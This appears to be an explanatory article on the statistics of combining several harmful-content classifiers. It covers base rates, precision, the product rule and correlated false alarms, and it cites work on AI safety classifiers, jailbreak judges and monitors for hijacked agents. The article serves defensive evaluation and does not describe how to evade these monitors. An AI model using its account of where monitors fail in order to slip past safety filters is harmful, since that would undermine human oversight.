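# Requiring several classifiers to agree before a request is flagged as harmful: the gain in precision and how correlated errors reduce it

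## Why false alarms outnumber true detections when harmful requests are rare

A harmful-request filter checks an AI model's traffic for requests or replies that could help someone do serious harm, such as instructions for making a nerve agent. It uses a classifier, a program (usually a trained model itself) that scores each text and flags it as harmful if the score passes a threshold. Developers often run several classifiers and have to decide how to combine their results into one action. One option is unanimity, where the system acts only when every classifier flags the same item. Unanimity reduces false alarms but lets more harmful items through. Whether that is a good trade depends on how bad the false-alarm problem is to begin with, and for rare harms it is much worse than most people would expect from a classifier's test scores.

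### What a filter reads and what a flag sets off

Classifiers differ in how much of a conversation they read. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes several designs from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. An input classifier reads only the user's request, and an output classifier reads only the model's reply. An exchange classifier starts with the request, then reads the reply in batches as the model produces it, keeping the request as context. Anthropic moved to exchange classifiers partly because some replies look harmless without the request they answer.

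The share of traffic that counts as harmful also depends on how "harmful" is defined. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) labels each conversation separately for intent, meaning an attempt to cause or obtain harm, and for content, meaning harmful material that actually appears. A user who asks for a defamatory message about a coworker and gets a refusal has shown intent, but the conversation contains no harmful content. The reverse can happen when a user asks for a summary of a public forum thread and the summary includes harmful material the user didn't intend to get. A filter that tracks intent will therefore look inaccurate when someone grades it on content.

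Most flags have mild consequences. OpenAI typically warns the user or blocks the reply, and bans accounts only rarely, according to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*. For suspicious cybersecurity work, the company may limit access to a model during a review, and OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* says that legitimate security research will occasionally trigger this. Trained staff review signs of planned violence in context and can ban the user, and the company notifies the police if the danger to others is imminent and credible, according to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). The same classifier error can therefore briefly annoy a user or, if the reviewer also errs, lead to a ban.

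### The four outcomes

Suppose a model receives 10 million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. A classifier flags 95% of the harmful requests and 0.1% of the harmless ones. Each request falls into one of four groups, depending on whether it is harmful and whether the classifier flags it.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 950 (true detections) | 50 (misses) | 1,000 |
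| Harmless | 9,999 (false alarms) | 9,989,001 (correct passes) | 9,999,000 |
| Total | 10,949 | 9,989,051 | 10,000,000 |

Four rates come out of this table, and most confusion about filters comes from mixing up their denominators.

- **Recall** is the share of all harmful items that the classifier flags: 950 of 1,000, or 95%.
- **False-alarm rate** is the share of all harmless items that it flags: 9,999 of 9,999,000, or 0.1%.
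- **Precision** is the share of flagged items that are harmful: 950 of 10,949, or about 8.7%.
- **Base rate** is the share of all traffic that is harmful: 1,000 of 10 million, or 0.01%.

A classifier that is wrong about only one harmless request in a thousand therefore produces more than ten false alarms for every true detection. Overall accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, does not reveal this problem. This classifier's accuracy is 99.90%, and a filter that never flagged anything would score 99.99%.

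With *b* for the base rate, *R* for recall and *F* for the false-alarm rate, the general formula is

precision = *bR* / (*bR* + (1 − *b*)*F*).

The number of true detections per false alarm is the odds that a request is harmful before it is flagged, *b*/(1 − *b*), multiplied by *R*/*F*. In the example, *R*/*F* is 0.95/0.001 = 950, so a flag multiplies those odds by 950. That is strong evidence by most standards, but the odds start at 1 to 9,999, so a flag raises them only to 950 to 9,999.

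Stefan Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) brought the argument into computer security. The base-rate fallacy is judging a positive result by the quality of the test while ignoring how rare the condition is. Axelsson introduces it with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for sick and healthy people alike, and a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill. He then imagines a small computer network that writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which touches ten records. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be genuine. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2% of alarms are genuine, and Axelsson writes that nobody will care by then when the alarm goes off.

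Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor, and the same is true in the running example. Perfect recall would raise precision only from 8.7% to 9.1%. A false-alarm rate ten times lower, with recall still at 95%, would raise it to 48.7%. This difference is the reason to consider requiring unanimity, which gives up some recall to lower the false-alarm rate.

The false-alarm rate improved slowly for a long time. In *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, Erbacher (2022) found that most machine-learning intrusion detectors still raised about 1 false alarm per 100 harmless events, and a rare few about 1 per 1,000. Filters for language models can now do better. The final system of Cunningham and colleagues flagged 0.05% of live traffic in a trial that ran alongside the working product. At that rate, it would still flag 5,000 of the 10 million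 requests in the example. If only 1,000 of those requests are harmful, precision can be at most 20%.

### How rare harm is in practice

The base rate varies by a factor of hundreds with the kind of harm. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives an initial estimate that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.05% contain signs of suicidal thinking. These users may need help and are not misusing the model, but the detection problem is the same, and a footnote compares it to detecting a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Berlin and Swanda use a base rate of 0.88% for harassment, taken from production traffic. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models can predict unethical behaviour by other models, uses a figure of roughly 8% for malicious queries of all kinds, but only as the closest available proxy.

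Here is how the classifier from the running example performs on 10 million items at each of these base rates and on an evenly balanced test set, with the same recall and false-alarm rate throughout.

| Base rate | True detections | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (balanced test set) | 4,750,000 | 5,000 | 99.9% |
| 8% (malicious queries, broadly defined) | 760,000 | 9,200 | 98.8% |
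| 0.88% (harassment) | 83,600 | 9,912 | 89.4% |
| 0.05% (signs of suicidal thinking) | 4,750 | 9,995 | 32.2% |
| 0.01% (signs of psychosis or mania) | 950 | 9,999 | 8.7% |

Below a base rate of 8%, the number of false alarms hardly changes. Nearly all traffic is harmless at each of these base rates, so the classifier wrongly flags about 10,000 harmless requests every time. The number of true detections, however, falls sharply as harmful requests become rarer. The same classifier can therefore be good enough for harassment and nearly useless, by itself, for a harm that is ninety times rarer.

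Builders seldom know the base rate well, so *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), which concerns defences against impersonation and fraud, recommends reporting precision across a plausible range of base rates. In its example, a defence stops 90% of attacks and interrupts 0.1% of benign interactions. If one interaction in 1,000 is an attack, 47.4% of the defence's interventions stop real attacks.

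### Why benchmark precision does not carry over

Test sets usually contain a far larger share of harmful requests than live traffic does, because a set with one harmful item in 10,000 would have to be enormous to measure recall. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) audited eleven evaluations of detectors for compromised or misbehaving AI agents. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of each test set that mixed bad and good cases, and no evaluation varied that share.

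When harmful items become rarer, precision falls, but recall and the false-alarm rate stay the same as long as the kinds of harmful and harmless items don't change. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (Ghorbanpour and Fraser, 2025) tested a Llama model on a collection of online comments, first with equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments and then with the natural mix, about 11% toxic. Recall was 98% both times, but precision was 76% on the balanced set and 28% on the natural one. The formula above also gives 28% when applied to the balanced results and the 11% share of toxic comments.

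*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) reports a more extreme case. Researchers who test jailbreaks, prompts that get a model past its safety training, use automated judges to decide whether a reply is harmful. Gao checked several judges against human labels on 596 replies. A purpose-built classifier had precision 0.835, recall 0.974 and accuracy 0.901, which looks respectable. These three numbers are enough to recover the full table of outcomes.

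Let *h* be the harmful share of the test set. The classifier misses 2.6% of harmful replies, or 0.026*h* of the whole set. For each true detection it raises 0.165/0.835 = 0.198 false alarms, and true detections make up 0.974*h* of the set, so false alarms make up about 0.192*h*. Together the two kinds of error must equal the 9.9% of verdicts that were wrong:

0.026*h* + 0.192*h* = 0.099, which gives *h* ≈ 0.45.

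About 270 of the 596 replies were harmful, and the classifier flagged 263 of them. It also flagged 52 of the 326 harmless replies, a false-alarm rate of 16%. At the same rates, in a million replies of which one in 1,000 is harmful, the classifier would flag 974 of the 1,000 harmful replies and about 159,000 of the 999,000 harmless ones. Its precision would be 974 out of roughly 160,000, or 0.6%.

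Even a judge with higher precision on the benchmark can raise mostly false alarms when harmful replies are rare. One general chat model that Gao prompted to act as a judge reached a precision of 0.94, with 3 false alarms among the 326 harmless replies, though it found only 17% of the harmful ones. If one reply in 1,000 were harmful, its precision would be about 1.9%.

The 0.6% is not a forecast for a live product, because every reply in that test set answers a harmful request, so even the harmless replies (refusals, evasions, failed attempts) are borderline. Most ordinary traffic is not, and the classifier would probably raise far fewer false alarms on it. Precision depends a good deal on the kind of harmless material. When Abbasi and colleagues held the attack rate at 2% and changed only the proportion of difficult harmless cases, one detector's precision varied between 0.039 and 0.117.

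A test can also underestimate the false alarm rate. Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration built a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons, and Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* reports a detection rate of 94.8%, no false alarms and 96.2% accuracy on synthetic prompts. In live use, the classifier flagged harmless conversations about news from the Middle East. The test could hardly have ruled this out, because it seems to have included few harmless prompts. With no false alarms, all the errors were misses, so the published percentages imply that about 73% of the prompts were harmful. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number of prompts at more than 300, which would leave about 80 harmless ones. Zero false alarms in 80 prompts is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence, with a true rate as high as 3.7%.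 At that rate, the 10 million requests of the running example would produce about 370,000 false alarms.

### Rules for combining verdicts

With more than one classifier, the system needs a rule that turns several verdicts into one.

Under the **all-must-agree rule**, also called the AND rule, the system flags an item only if every classifier flags it. Under the **any-flag rule**, or OR rule, one flag is enough. The **majority rule** requires flags from more than half of the classifiers. Gao used the majority rule for the human labels, so agreement between two of three annotators decided whether a reply counted as harmful.

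A **cascade** runs its classifiers in sequence and passes only the items that one stage flags to the next. In an early version of the system that Cunningham and colleagues built, the first classifier checked all traffic and passed about 10% of it to a second one that used more compute. If the system acts only on what the last stage flags, a cascade of fixed yes/no classifiers gives the same verdicts as requiring all of them to agree, but it uses less compute because most items never reach the later stages.

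A product that has an input classifier and an output classifier, either of which can block an exchange, uses an any-flag rule. This is easily mistaken for an all-must-agree rule because a request must pass both classifiers to get an answer. Under an any-flag rule, each added classifier can catch harm that the others missed, but it can also block harmless requests that the others would have allowed, so recall and the false-alarm rate can only rise or stay the same. The same thing happens when one classifier checks many pieces of a single item. AlignmentCheck, a monitor for AI agents, examines an agent's actions one at a time, and its standard rule flags the whole run if any action is flagged. Abbasi and colleagues calculated a precision of 0.096 for AlignmentCheck with an openly available model at a 2% attack rate. Under an all-must-agree rule, each added classifier can only lower recall and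 the false-alarm rate or leave them unchanged, because it must also flag the item before the system acts.

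## Calculate the gain when classifiers err independently

When all classifiers must agree, the loss in recall and the reduction in false alarms both depend on how often the classifiers make the same mistakes. The textbook calculation assumes conditional independence, which means that within the harmful requests, and separately within the harmless ones, one classifier's verdict gives no information about another's. Real classifiers seldom meet this assumption in full, but the calculation gives a baseline for comparing them and shows why the rule seems so attractive in theory.

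### The product rule

In the running example, one classifier flags 950 of the 1,000 harmful requests. If the errors are conditionally independent, a second classifier still flags 95% of those 950, so both flag 902.5 on average. The first classifier also flags 9,999 of the 9,999,000 harmless requests, and the second flags 0.1% of those, or about 10.

The same argument works for any number of classifiers. With recalls *R*₁ to *R*ₖ and false-alarm rates *F*₁ to *F*ₖ,

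joint recall = *R*₁ × *R*₂ × … × *R*ₖ

joint false-alarm rate = *F*₁ × *F*₂ × … × *F*ₖ.

The rule has other names in other fields. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* (Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou, 2025) lists "all heuristic", "believe-the-negative rule", "conjunctive positivity criterion" and "orthogonal testing". *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (Kallas, 2025) gives the same two products for a central unit that collects yes/no reports from several sensors.

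Precision follows from the odds. Under conditional independence, each further flag multiplies them by its own *R*/*F*, just as the first one does:

odds that a flagged item is harmful = *b*/(1 − *b*) × *R*₁/*F*₁ × *R*₂/*F*₂ × … × *R*ₖ/*F*ₖ.

In the running example, one flag gives odds of 950 to 9,999 that the request is harmful. A second flag multiplies those odds by another 950, raising them to about 90 to 1, a precision of 98.9%.

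| Classifiers that must all flag | Recall | Harmful requests missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 50 | 9,999 | 8.7% |
| 2 | 90.25% | 97.5 | 10 | 98.9% |
| 3 | 85.7% | 142.6 | 0.01 | 99.999% |

The second classifier removes 9,989 false alarms and loses 47.5 true detections, or about 210 false alarms removed for each detection lost. A third classifier loses another 45 detections but can remove only the ten remaining false alarms. Its row also implies a rate of one false alarm per billion harmless requests. No test set of ordinary size could confirm that rate, so it depends entirely on the independence assumption.

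A third classifier makes more sense when the individual classifiers are weaker. Suppose that each flags 1% of harmless requests, the rate Erbacher found in most machine-learning intrusion detectors, and catches 95% of harmful requests. The ratio *R*/*F* is then only 95. Requiring two such classifiers to agree leaves about 1,000 false alarms, for a precision of 47.4%, while requiring three leaves about 10, for a precision of 98.8%.

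The classifiers need not be equally good. Pairing the classifier from the running example with one that catches 80% of harm and flags 1% of harmless requests gives about 100 false alarms and a precision of 88.4%, but recall falls to 76%. A weak second classifier can remove many false alarms and still be a poor choice. Daugman's *Combining Multiple Biometrics* gives a case where a strong identity test makes fewer total errors alone than when combined with a weaker one.

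When classifiers output probabilities, the odds those probabilities imply can be multiplied only if the base rate is counted once. According to *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026), multiplying odds is correct when the reports rest on conditionally independent evidence and a common prior, which for a filter means the same base rate. If a classifier's probabilities match the frequencies in live traffic, it reports 8.7% for a flagged request in the running example, which already reflects how rare harm is. Multiplying the odds from two such reports, 0.095 × 0.095, counts the base rate twice and gives 0.009, or a probability of 0.9%, which is lower than either report alone even though both classifiers flagged the request. Dividing the product by the original odds of 1 to 9,999 corrects this and gives odds of 90 to 1.

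### Why independence must hold within each class

Across all traffic, the verdicts of two good classifiers are correlated, as they should be. UCSF's *Multiple tests and multivariable decision rules*, a textbook chapter on medical tests, explains that patients with one abnormal result are more likely to have a second simply because they are more likely to be ill. A doctor can tell whether the tests repeat each other's errors only by looking at ill and healthy patients separately.

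In the running example, each classifier flags 10,949 of the 10 million requests. If their verdicts were independent across all traffic, both classifiers would flag the same request only about 12 times. If their errors are instead independent within each class (harmful or benign), both flag the same request about 912 times, and all but about ten of those requests are harmful.

The algebra gives the same answer. Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. When errors are independent within each class, the covariance of two classifiers' verdicts across all traffic is

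*b*(1 − *b*)(*R*₁ − *F*₁)(*R*₂ − *F*₂).

If two classifiers err independently among harmful requests and among harmless ones, and the traffic contains both, their flags are uncorrelated across all traffic only when at least one classifier flags harmful and harmless requests equally often. That classifier is useless for telling them apart.

The share of items on which two classifiers return the same verdict is also a poor guide to how much their errors overlap. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, point out that two independent models with 90% accuracy will match on at least 81% of items by chance, because both are right that often. With only two possible verdicts, they also match on the 1% of items that both get wrong. If the classifiers in the running example err independently, they are expected to match on 99.8% of requests,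 nearly all of them harmless requests that both pass. If they shared every error, they would match on 100%, only 0.2 percentage points more.

Even a check for independence within the harmless class can miss correlated false alarms if it counts the requests that both classifiers pass instead of those that both flag. Böttcher and colleagues compared nine antibody tests in pairs. Among infected people, both tests were positive 1.42 times as often as independence predicts, on average. Among uninfected people, both were negative 0.99 times as often as predicted. This second ratio stays close to 1 when false alarms are rare, even if the false alarms are strongly correlated. Suppose two classifiers, each with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, flagged exactly the same harmless requests. Both would pass 99.9% of harmless requests, where independence predicts 99.8%, a ratio of 1.001. But there would be 1,000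 times as many joint false alarms as independence predicts.

Joint recall is higher than the product rule predicts if the classifiers tend to catch the same harmful requests, but so is the joint false-alarm rate if they tend to flag the same harmless ones. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) describes both effects for medical tests. When harm is rare, the increase in false alarms usually matters far more, because the false-alarm rate has much more room to rise than recall does.

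The UCSF chapter has real data in which both effects appear. Researchers examined 5,556 fetuses with two ultrasound tests for Down syndrome, which 333 of them had. One test measures fluid at the back of the neck, and the other looks for a missing nasal bone. The product rule can be checked against the counts directly:

| | Affected (333) | Unaffected (5,223) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neck test flags | 212 | 478 | 31% |
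| Nasal bone test flags | 229 | 129 | 64% |
| Both flag, if independent | 146 | 12 | 92.5% |
| Both flag, actual count | 158 | 36 | 81% |

The two tests together caught 12 more affected fetuses than independence predicts, but they also raised three times as many joint false alarms. A possible cause, according to the chapter, is that some healthy fetuses develop slowly or are younger than their estimated age, either of which can set off both tests. Requiring both tests to flag still raised precision a good deal, but less than the formula predicted.

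Classifiers can also make correlated errors because they share an underlying model. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) uses three AI classifiers to identify members of the public among the speakers at city council meetings. It gives the product rule for false alarms, but states that its classifiers violate independence because they all use the same model. Their individual accuracies are between 84.7% and 86.7%, and a majority vote reaches 87.7%. Independent errors would have produced about 94%. Giving the classifiers different inputs evidently made their mistakes differ, but only a little.

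### Limits that hold without independence

Some of the calculation survives with no assumption about dependence at all. The system can't flag more harmful requests than its least sensitive classifier does, so joint recall is at most the lowest individual recall. For the lower limit, count misses. The system misses a harmful request if any classifier misses it, and the worst case is that no two classifiers miss the same one. The miss rates then add up, which gives

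*R*₁ + *R*₂ + … + *R*ₖ − (*k* − 1) ≤ joint recall ≤ lowest individual recall,

with zero as the lower limit if the sum on the left is negative. The joint false-alarm rate obeys the same kind of inequality. For any usable classifiers the left side is negative there, so the joint false-alarm rate lies between zero and the lowest individual rate. These are the Boole–Fréchet inequalities, and Böttcher and colleagues note that no tighter limits are possible for someone who knows only the individual rates.

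With two classifiers in the running example:

| | Lower limit | Under independence | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint recall | 90% | 90.25% | 95% |
| False alarms | 0 | 10 | 9,999 |
| Precision | 8.3% | 98.9% | 100% |

A builder who knows only the classifiers' individual rates can therefore predict recall to within five percentage points but can predict almost nothing about precision. Independence gives close to the lowest possible recall and close to the fewest possible false alarms. If the classifiers are dependent, recall will probably be a little higher than the product rule predicts, but there could be far more false alarms.

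With three classifiers, recall lies between 85% and 95%, and the false-alarm limits do not change. We cannot conclude from the individual error rates alone that a third classifier removes any false alarms.

### The exact condition for a gain in precision

Requiring a second flag can lower precision from the 8.7% that one classifier achieves alone to as little as 8.3%.

Suppose the first classifier flags *H* harmful and *N* harmless items, both more than zero. Of these, the second classifier flags a share *u* of the harmful items and a share *v* of the harmless ones. The odds that a flagged item is harmful are *H*/*N* with the first classifier alone and *uH*/(*vN*) when both must agree, so the second classifier multiplies the odds by *u*/*v*. Precision rises when the odds rise, so it rises exactly when *u* is greater than *v*, meaning that the second classifier flags a larger share of the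 harmful items than of the harmless ones. If *v* is zero and *u* is not, no false alarms remain and precision is 100%.

Requiring two classifiers to agree can lower precision. In one example, the first classifier flags 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, for a precision of 50%. The second flags 80 of those harmful requests and 95 of the harmless ones. Precision falls to 80 out of 175, or about 46%, and the system misses 20 harmful requests that the first classifier caught.

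Adding a second classifier can lower precision even if that classifier is a good one. Under conditional independence, *u* is its recall and *v* is its false-alarm rate, so any classifier that does better than chance will raise precision. Without independence, those two rates don't determine whether precision rises or falls. Suppose two classifiers from the running example, each with 95% recall and a 0.1% false-alarm rate, have independent misses but identical false alarms. Then *u* is 95% and *v* is 100%. Both classifiers flag 902.5 of the harmful requests and all 9,999 of the original false alarms, so precision drops from 8.7% with either classifier alone to 8.3%, and recall drops from 95% to 90.25%.

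Fanshawe and colleagues say that requiring two positive tests raises precision in most realistic scenarios, though it may not when the tests are highly correlated and the correlation differs between ill and healthy patients. Their own data come from patients who took the same stool test for colorectal cancer twice, which is much like requiring a classifier to agree with a copy of itself. The first test flagged 9 of the 10 patients with cancer and 129 of the 1,299 without. The second flagged 8 of those 9 (*u* = 89%) and 63 of those 129 (*v* = 49%), which raised precision from 6.5% to 11.3%. The product rule would have given about 40%. Ten cancers are too few to estimate *u* confidently, but with 129 false alarms it is fairly clear that the repeat test removed only about half of them.

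For a third or later classifier, the same condition applies to the items that all the earlier ones have flagged. This group changes as classifiers are added, so a classifier that would raise precision if added early can lower it if added later. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) gives an example with witnesses at a police line-up. Half of the suspects are guilty. A witness at a fair line-up picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. In 1% of cases the line-up is biased, perhaps because the suspect looks conspicuous, and each witness then has a 90% chance of picking the suspect, guilty or not.

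With these figures, the probability of guilt is 93.8% after three witnesses all identify the suspect. A fourth identification lowers it to 92.0%, and after ten identifications it is about 59%. Among suspects whom three witnesses have identified, about three quarters of the innocent ones come from biased line-ups. A fourth witness, though exactly as reliable as the first, therefore picks 71% of the innocent suspects in this group and only 54% of the guilty ones, so *v* is greater than *u*.

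Some harmless requests, such as a toxicology student's question that names a nerve agent, set off every classifier for the same reason. Requiring another classifier with the same weakness to agree doesn't remove these false alarms, but it still makes the filter miss more harmful requests.

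## Calculate how correlated false alarms reduce the gain

A builder can account for shared false alarms by adding one number to the product rule, the correlation between two classifiers' errors on harmless requests. Even a small correlation removes most of the precision gain that the product rule predicts.

### The correction for two classifiers

For harmless requests only, we score each classifier 1 if it flags the request and 0 if it passes it. Each classifier's average score is its false-alarm rate, *F*₁ or *F*₂. The product of the two scores is 1 only when both classifiers flag the request, so its average is the joint false-alarm rate. The covariance of the scores is therefore the joint rate minus *F*₁*F*₂.

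The error correlation, phi, is this covariance divided by the square root of the product of the two variances. A yes/no value with average *F* has variance *F*(1 − *F*), which gives

joint false-alarm rate = *F*₁*F*₂ + phi × √(*F*₁(1 − *F*₁)*F*₂(1 − *F*₂)).

The first term is the product rule, and the second corrects for correlation. Joint recall follows the same formula, with recalls in place of false-alarm rates and a separate phi for harmful requests. Medical researchers also model the two classes separately. *Comparison of Two Bayesian Methods* defines one correlation for patients who have a disease and another for those who don't. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs* uses a separate covariance term for each class in its analysis of tests for an intestinal disease in sheep.

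In the running example, both false-alarm rates are 0.001, so the joint false-alarm rate is 0.000001 + phi × 0.000999. Here are the results for the 9,999,000 harmless requests, with joint recall held at 90.25%.

| Phi among harmless requests | Joint false alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 98.9% |
| 0.001 | 20 | 97.8% |
| 0.01 | 110 | 89.1% |
| 0.1 | 1,009 | 47.2% |
| 0.3 | 3,007 | 23.1% |
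| 1 | 9,999 | 8.3% |

Compared with independent errors, a correlation of only 0.1 multiplies the false alarms by 100 and cuts precision by half. Dividing the joint false-alarm rate by the first classifier's rate gives the share of its false alarms that the second repeats. When both classifiers have the same false-alarm rate *F*, this share is *F* + phi × (1 − *F*), which is almost exactly phi if *F* is tiny. With a phi of 0.1, the second classifier therefore flags about 10% of the harmless requests that the first one flags, although it flags only 0.1% of harmless requests overall.

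Correlation multiplies joint false alarms by a much smaller factor when false alarms are common. With phi at 0.1, two classifiers that each flag 10% of harmless requests produce 1.9 times as many joint false alarms as they would if their false alarms were independent. The factor is about 11 at 1% each and about 101 at 0.1% each. If phi stays at 0.1, making both classifiers' false-alarm rates ten times lower reduces their joint false alarms by a factor of about ten, compared with 100 under independence.

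Negative correlation can't help much, because the joint rate can't fall below zero. In the running example, the lowest possible phi is about −0.001, which removes the ten false alarms that would remain under independence.

Phi is also hard to compare between pairs whose false-alarm rates differ. Suppose the second classifier flags 1% of harmless requests and the first still flags 0.1%. Even if the second repeats all of the first's false alarms, phi is only 0.31, because most of the second's false alarms are on requests the first doesn't flag. Reading 0.31 as an overlap of about a third would badly understate how many of the first's false alarms the second repeats. The share of the first's false alarms that the second repeats, which is 100% here, is easier to interpret.

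Engineers who build redundant hardware use a similar measure, the beta-factor, which is the probability that when one channel fails, the others have failed too from a common cause. *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) cites a range of 0.07 to 0.4, based on limited data. If two classifiers in the running example repeated each other's false alarms at those rates, 700 false alarms would remain at the low end and 4,000 at the high end, giving precision of 56% and 18% respectively. Classifiers' errors may overlap more or less than the failures of pumps and valves do, but these figures illustrate how much fairly ordinary dependence would reduce precision.

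### Correlation among harmful requests matters less

Positive correlation between the classifiers on harmful requests raises joint recall slightly. If each classifier has 95% recall, joint recall is 0.9025 + phi × 0.0475, so a phi of 0.3 raises it from 90.25% to about 91.7%, or 14 more harmful requests caught. The same phi on harmless requests adds 2,997 false alarms. If phi is 0.3 in both classes, precision is 23.4%, only slightly above the 23.1% in the table.

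The Down syndrome counts in the UCSF chapter show the same imbalance. The correlation among unaffected fetuses had by far the larger effect, even though phi was only 0.10 in that group, compared with 0.16 among affected fetuses.

When both classifiers must agree, the ideal pair catches the same harmful requests but raises false alarms on different harmless ones. A rule that flags a request when either classifier does needs the opposite, so a pair chosen for one rule may suit the other badly. Recall under the either-classifier rule rises when verdicts on harmful requests are negatively correlated, as Fanshawe and colleagues point out for medical tests, because each classifier then catches what the other misses. The false-alarm rate under that rule is lowest when the classifiers flag the same harmless requests, because each of those requests counts only once.

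Builders can train classifiers specifically for the all-must-agree rule. In face verification, a system can accept a person's claimed identity only if every classifier accepts it. Wrongly accepting an impostor then corresponds to a false alarm, and wrongly rejecting a genuine user corresponds to a miss. On the AR face database, classifiers trained for this rule on different parts of the data wrongly accepted 3.3% of impostors and wrongly rejected 2.4% of genuine users, compared with 4.3% and 3.8% for classifiers designed without regard to the rule. Changing a threshold alone would not normally reduce both kinds of error. A filter for rare harm needs a false-alarm rate far below 3%, and the improvement may be different at that rate.

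### Why independently built classifiers make the same mistakes

Classifiers can make correlated errors even if their builders never share data, code or ideas. The explanation comes from research on software for aircraft and nuclear plants, which engineers hoped to make more reliable by having separate teams write programs for the same task and combining the programs' outputs by vote. The expected benefit of this method, called N-version programming, depended on the programs failing independently.

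Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that separate development doesn't guarantee this. They imagined drawing programs at random from all those that programmers might write for a task, and defined θ(*x*) as the share of these programs that would fail on input *x*. For a filter, θ(*x*) can stand for the share of classifiers, out of all those a development process might produce, that would flag a harmless request *x*. θ is close to zero for a question about cooking pasta and high for the toxicology student's question.

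Now draw two classifiers independently and give both the same harmless request. The chance that both flag it is θ(*x*)², so for any one request their verdicts are independent. Across all harmless requests, each classifier's expected false-alarm rate *F* is the average of θ, and the expected joint rate is the average of θ². The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance, so

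joint false-alarm rate = *F*² + variance of θ.

The variance is zero only if every harmless request is equally likely to cause a false alarm, which is hardly plausible for real traffic. Otherwise, two independently built classifiers will on average share more false alarms than the product rule predicts. Comparing their joint rate with the earlier formula shows that phi equals the variance of θ divided by *F*(1 − *F*), so phi measures how unevenly the risk of a false alarm is spread over harmless requests. For *k* classifiers, the joint rate is the average of θ^*k*, which is never below *F*^*k*.

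Littlewood uses two emergency cooling pumps to explain correlated failures. If one pump fails to start, conditions are probably harsh, so the other pump is more likely to fail too. Similarly, a false alarm from one classifier is evidence that the request looks dangerous, so the next classifier is more likely to raise a false alarm too.

θ does not have to vary greatly to reduce the gain. Eckhardt and Lee had no data on real programs, so they used a hypothetical example in which about 99% of inputs never cause a failure, no input makes more than 10% of the programs fail, and the average failure rate is about 1 in 5,000. Their figures imply a phi of only 0.03, but two programs would fail together about 145 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. Eckhardt and Lee calculated that a majority vote among five such programs would make failures about 100 times rarer than with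 one program. If the programs failed independently, the vote would make failures more than 100,000 times rarer.

These results describe classifiers that come from the same development process. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs developed by different methods. Each method then has its own θ, and the variance in the formula gives way to a covariance:

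joint false-alarm rate = *F*₁*F*₂ + covariance of θ₁ and θ₂.

A covariance can be zero or negative, so different methods can in theory do better than independence.

For example, suppose that 1% of harmless requests each have a 10% chance of setting off a classifier built by method A, and that the rest never do. The false-alarm rate is 0.1%, as in the running example, and two classifiers built by method A would share about 1,000 false alarms. Suppose method B has the same false-alarm rate but different difficult requests. If a tenth of method A's difficult requests are also difficult for method B, a classifier of each kind would share about 100 false alarms. If none are, they would share none. The first reduction removes about 900 shared false alarms and the second only about 100, so a builder can gain a great deal from using different methods even if the classifiers don't share fewer false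 alarms than independent ones would.

The models do not predict how large the correlation will be. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, note that estimating θ for even one input would require many independently developed programs, and most projects have only two or three. A builder therefore has to measure how often the chosen classifiers raise false alarms together.

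### What happened with 27 separately written programs

The best-known test of the independence assumption is a 1986 experiment that Knight and Leveson describe in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine to write a program that decides whether radar reflections come from a threatening missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each of the 27 programs had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it.

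Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program. Six programs never failed, and 23 gave correct results on more than 99.9% of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, and eight failed together on two of these. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced only about 126 such tests. Knight and Leveson rejected independence with a test statistic of 100.5, where 2.33 would have been enough at the 99% level.

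The overlap varied widely between pairs of programs. One Virginia program failed on 323 tests, and a California program failed on all of them. The California program failed 936 times in total, so independent failures would produce fewer than one joint failure on average. Phi for this pair is 0.59, the highest value possible with such unequal failure rates. Another California program failed 260 times but never on the same test as any Virginia program, which is roughly what independent failures would produce.

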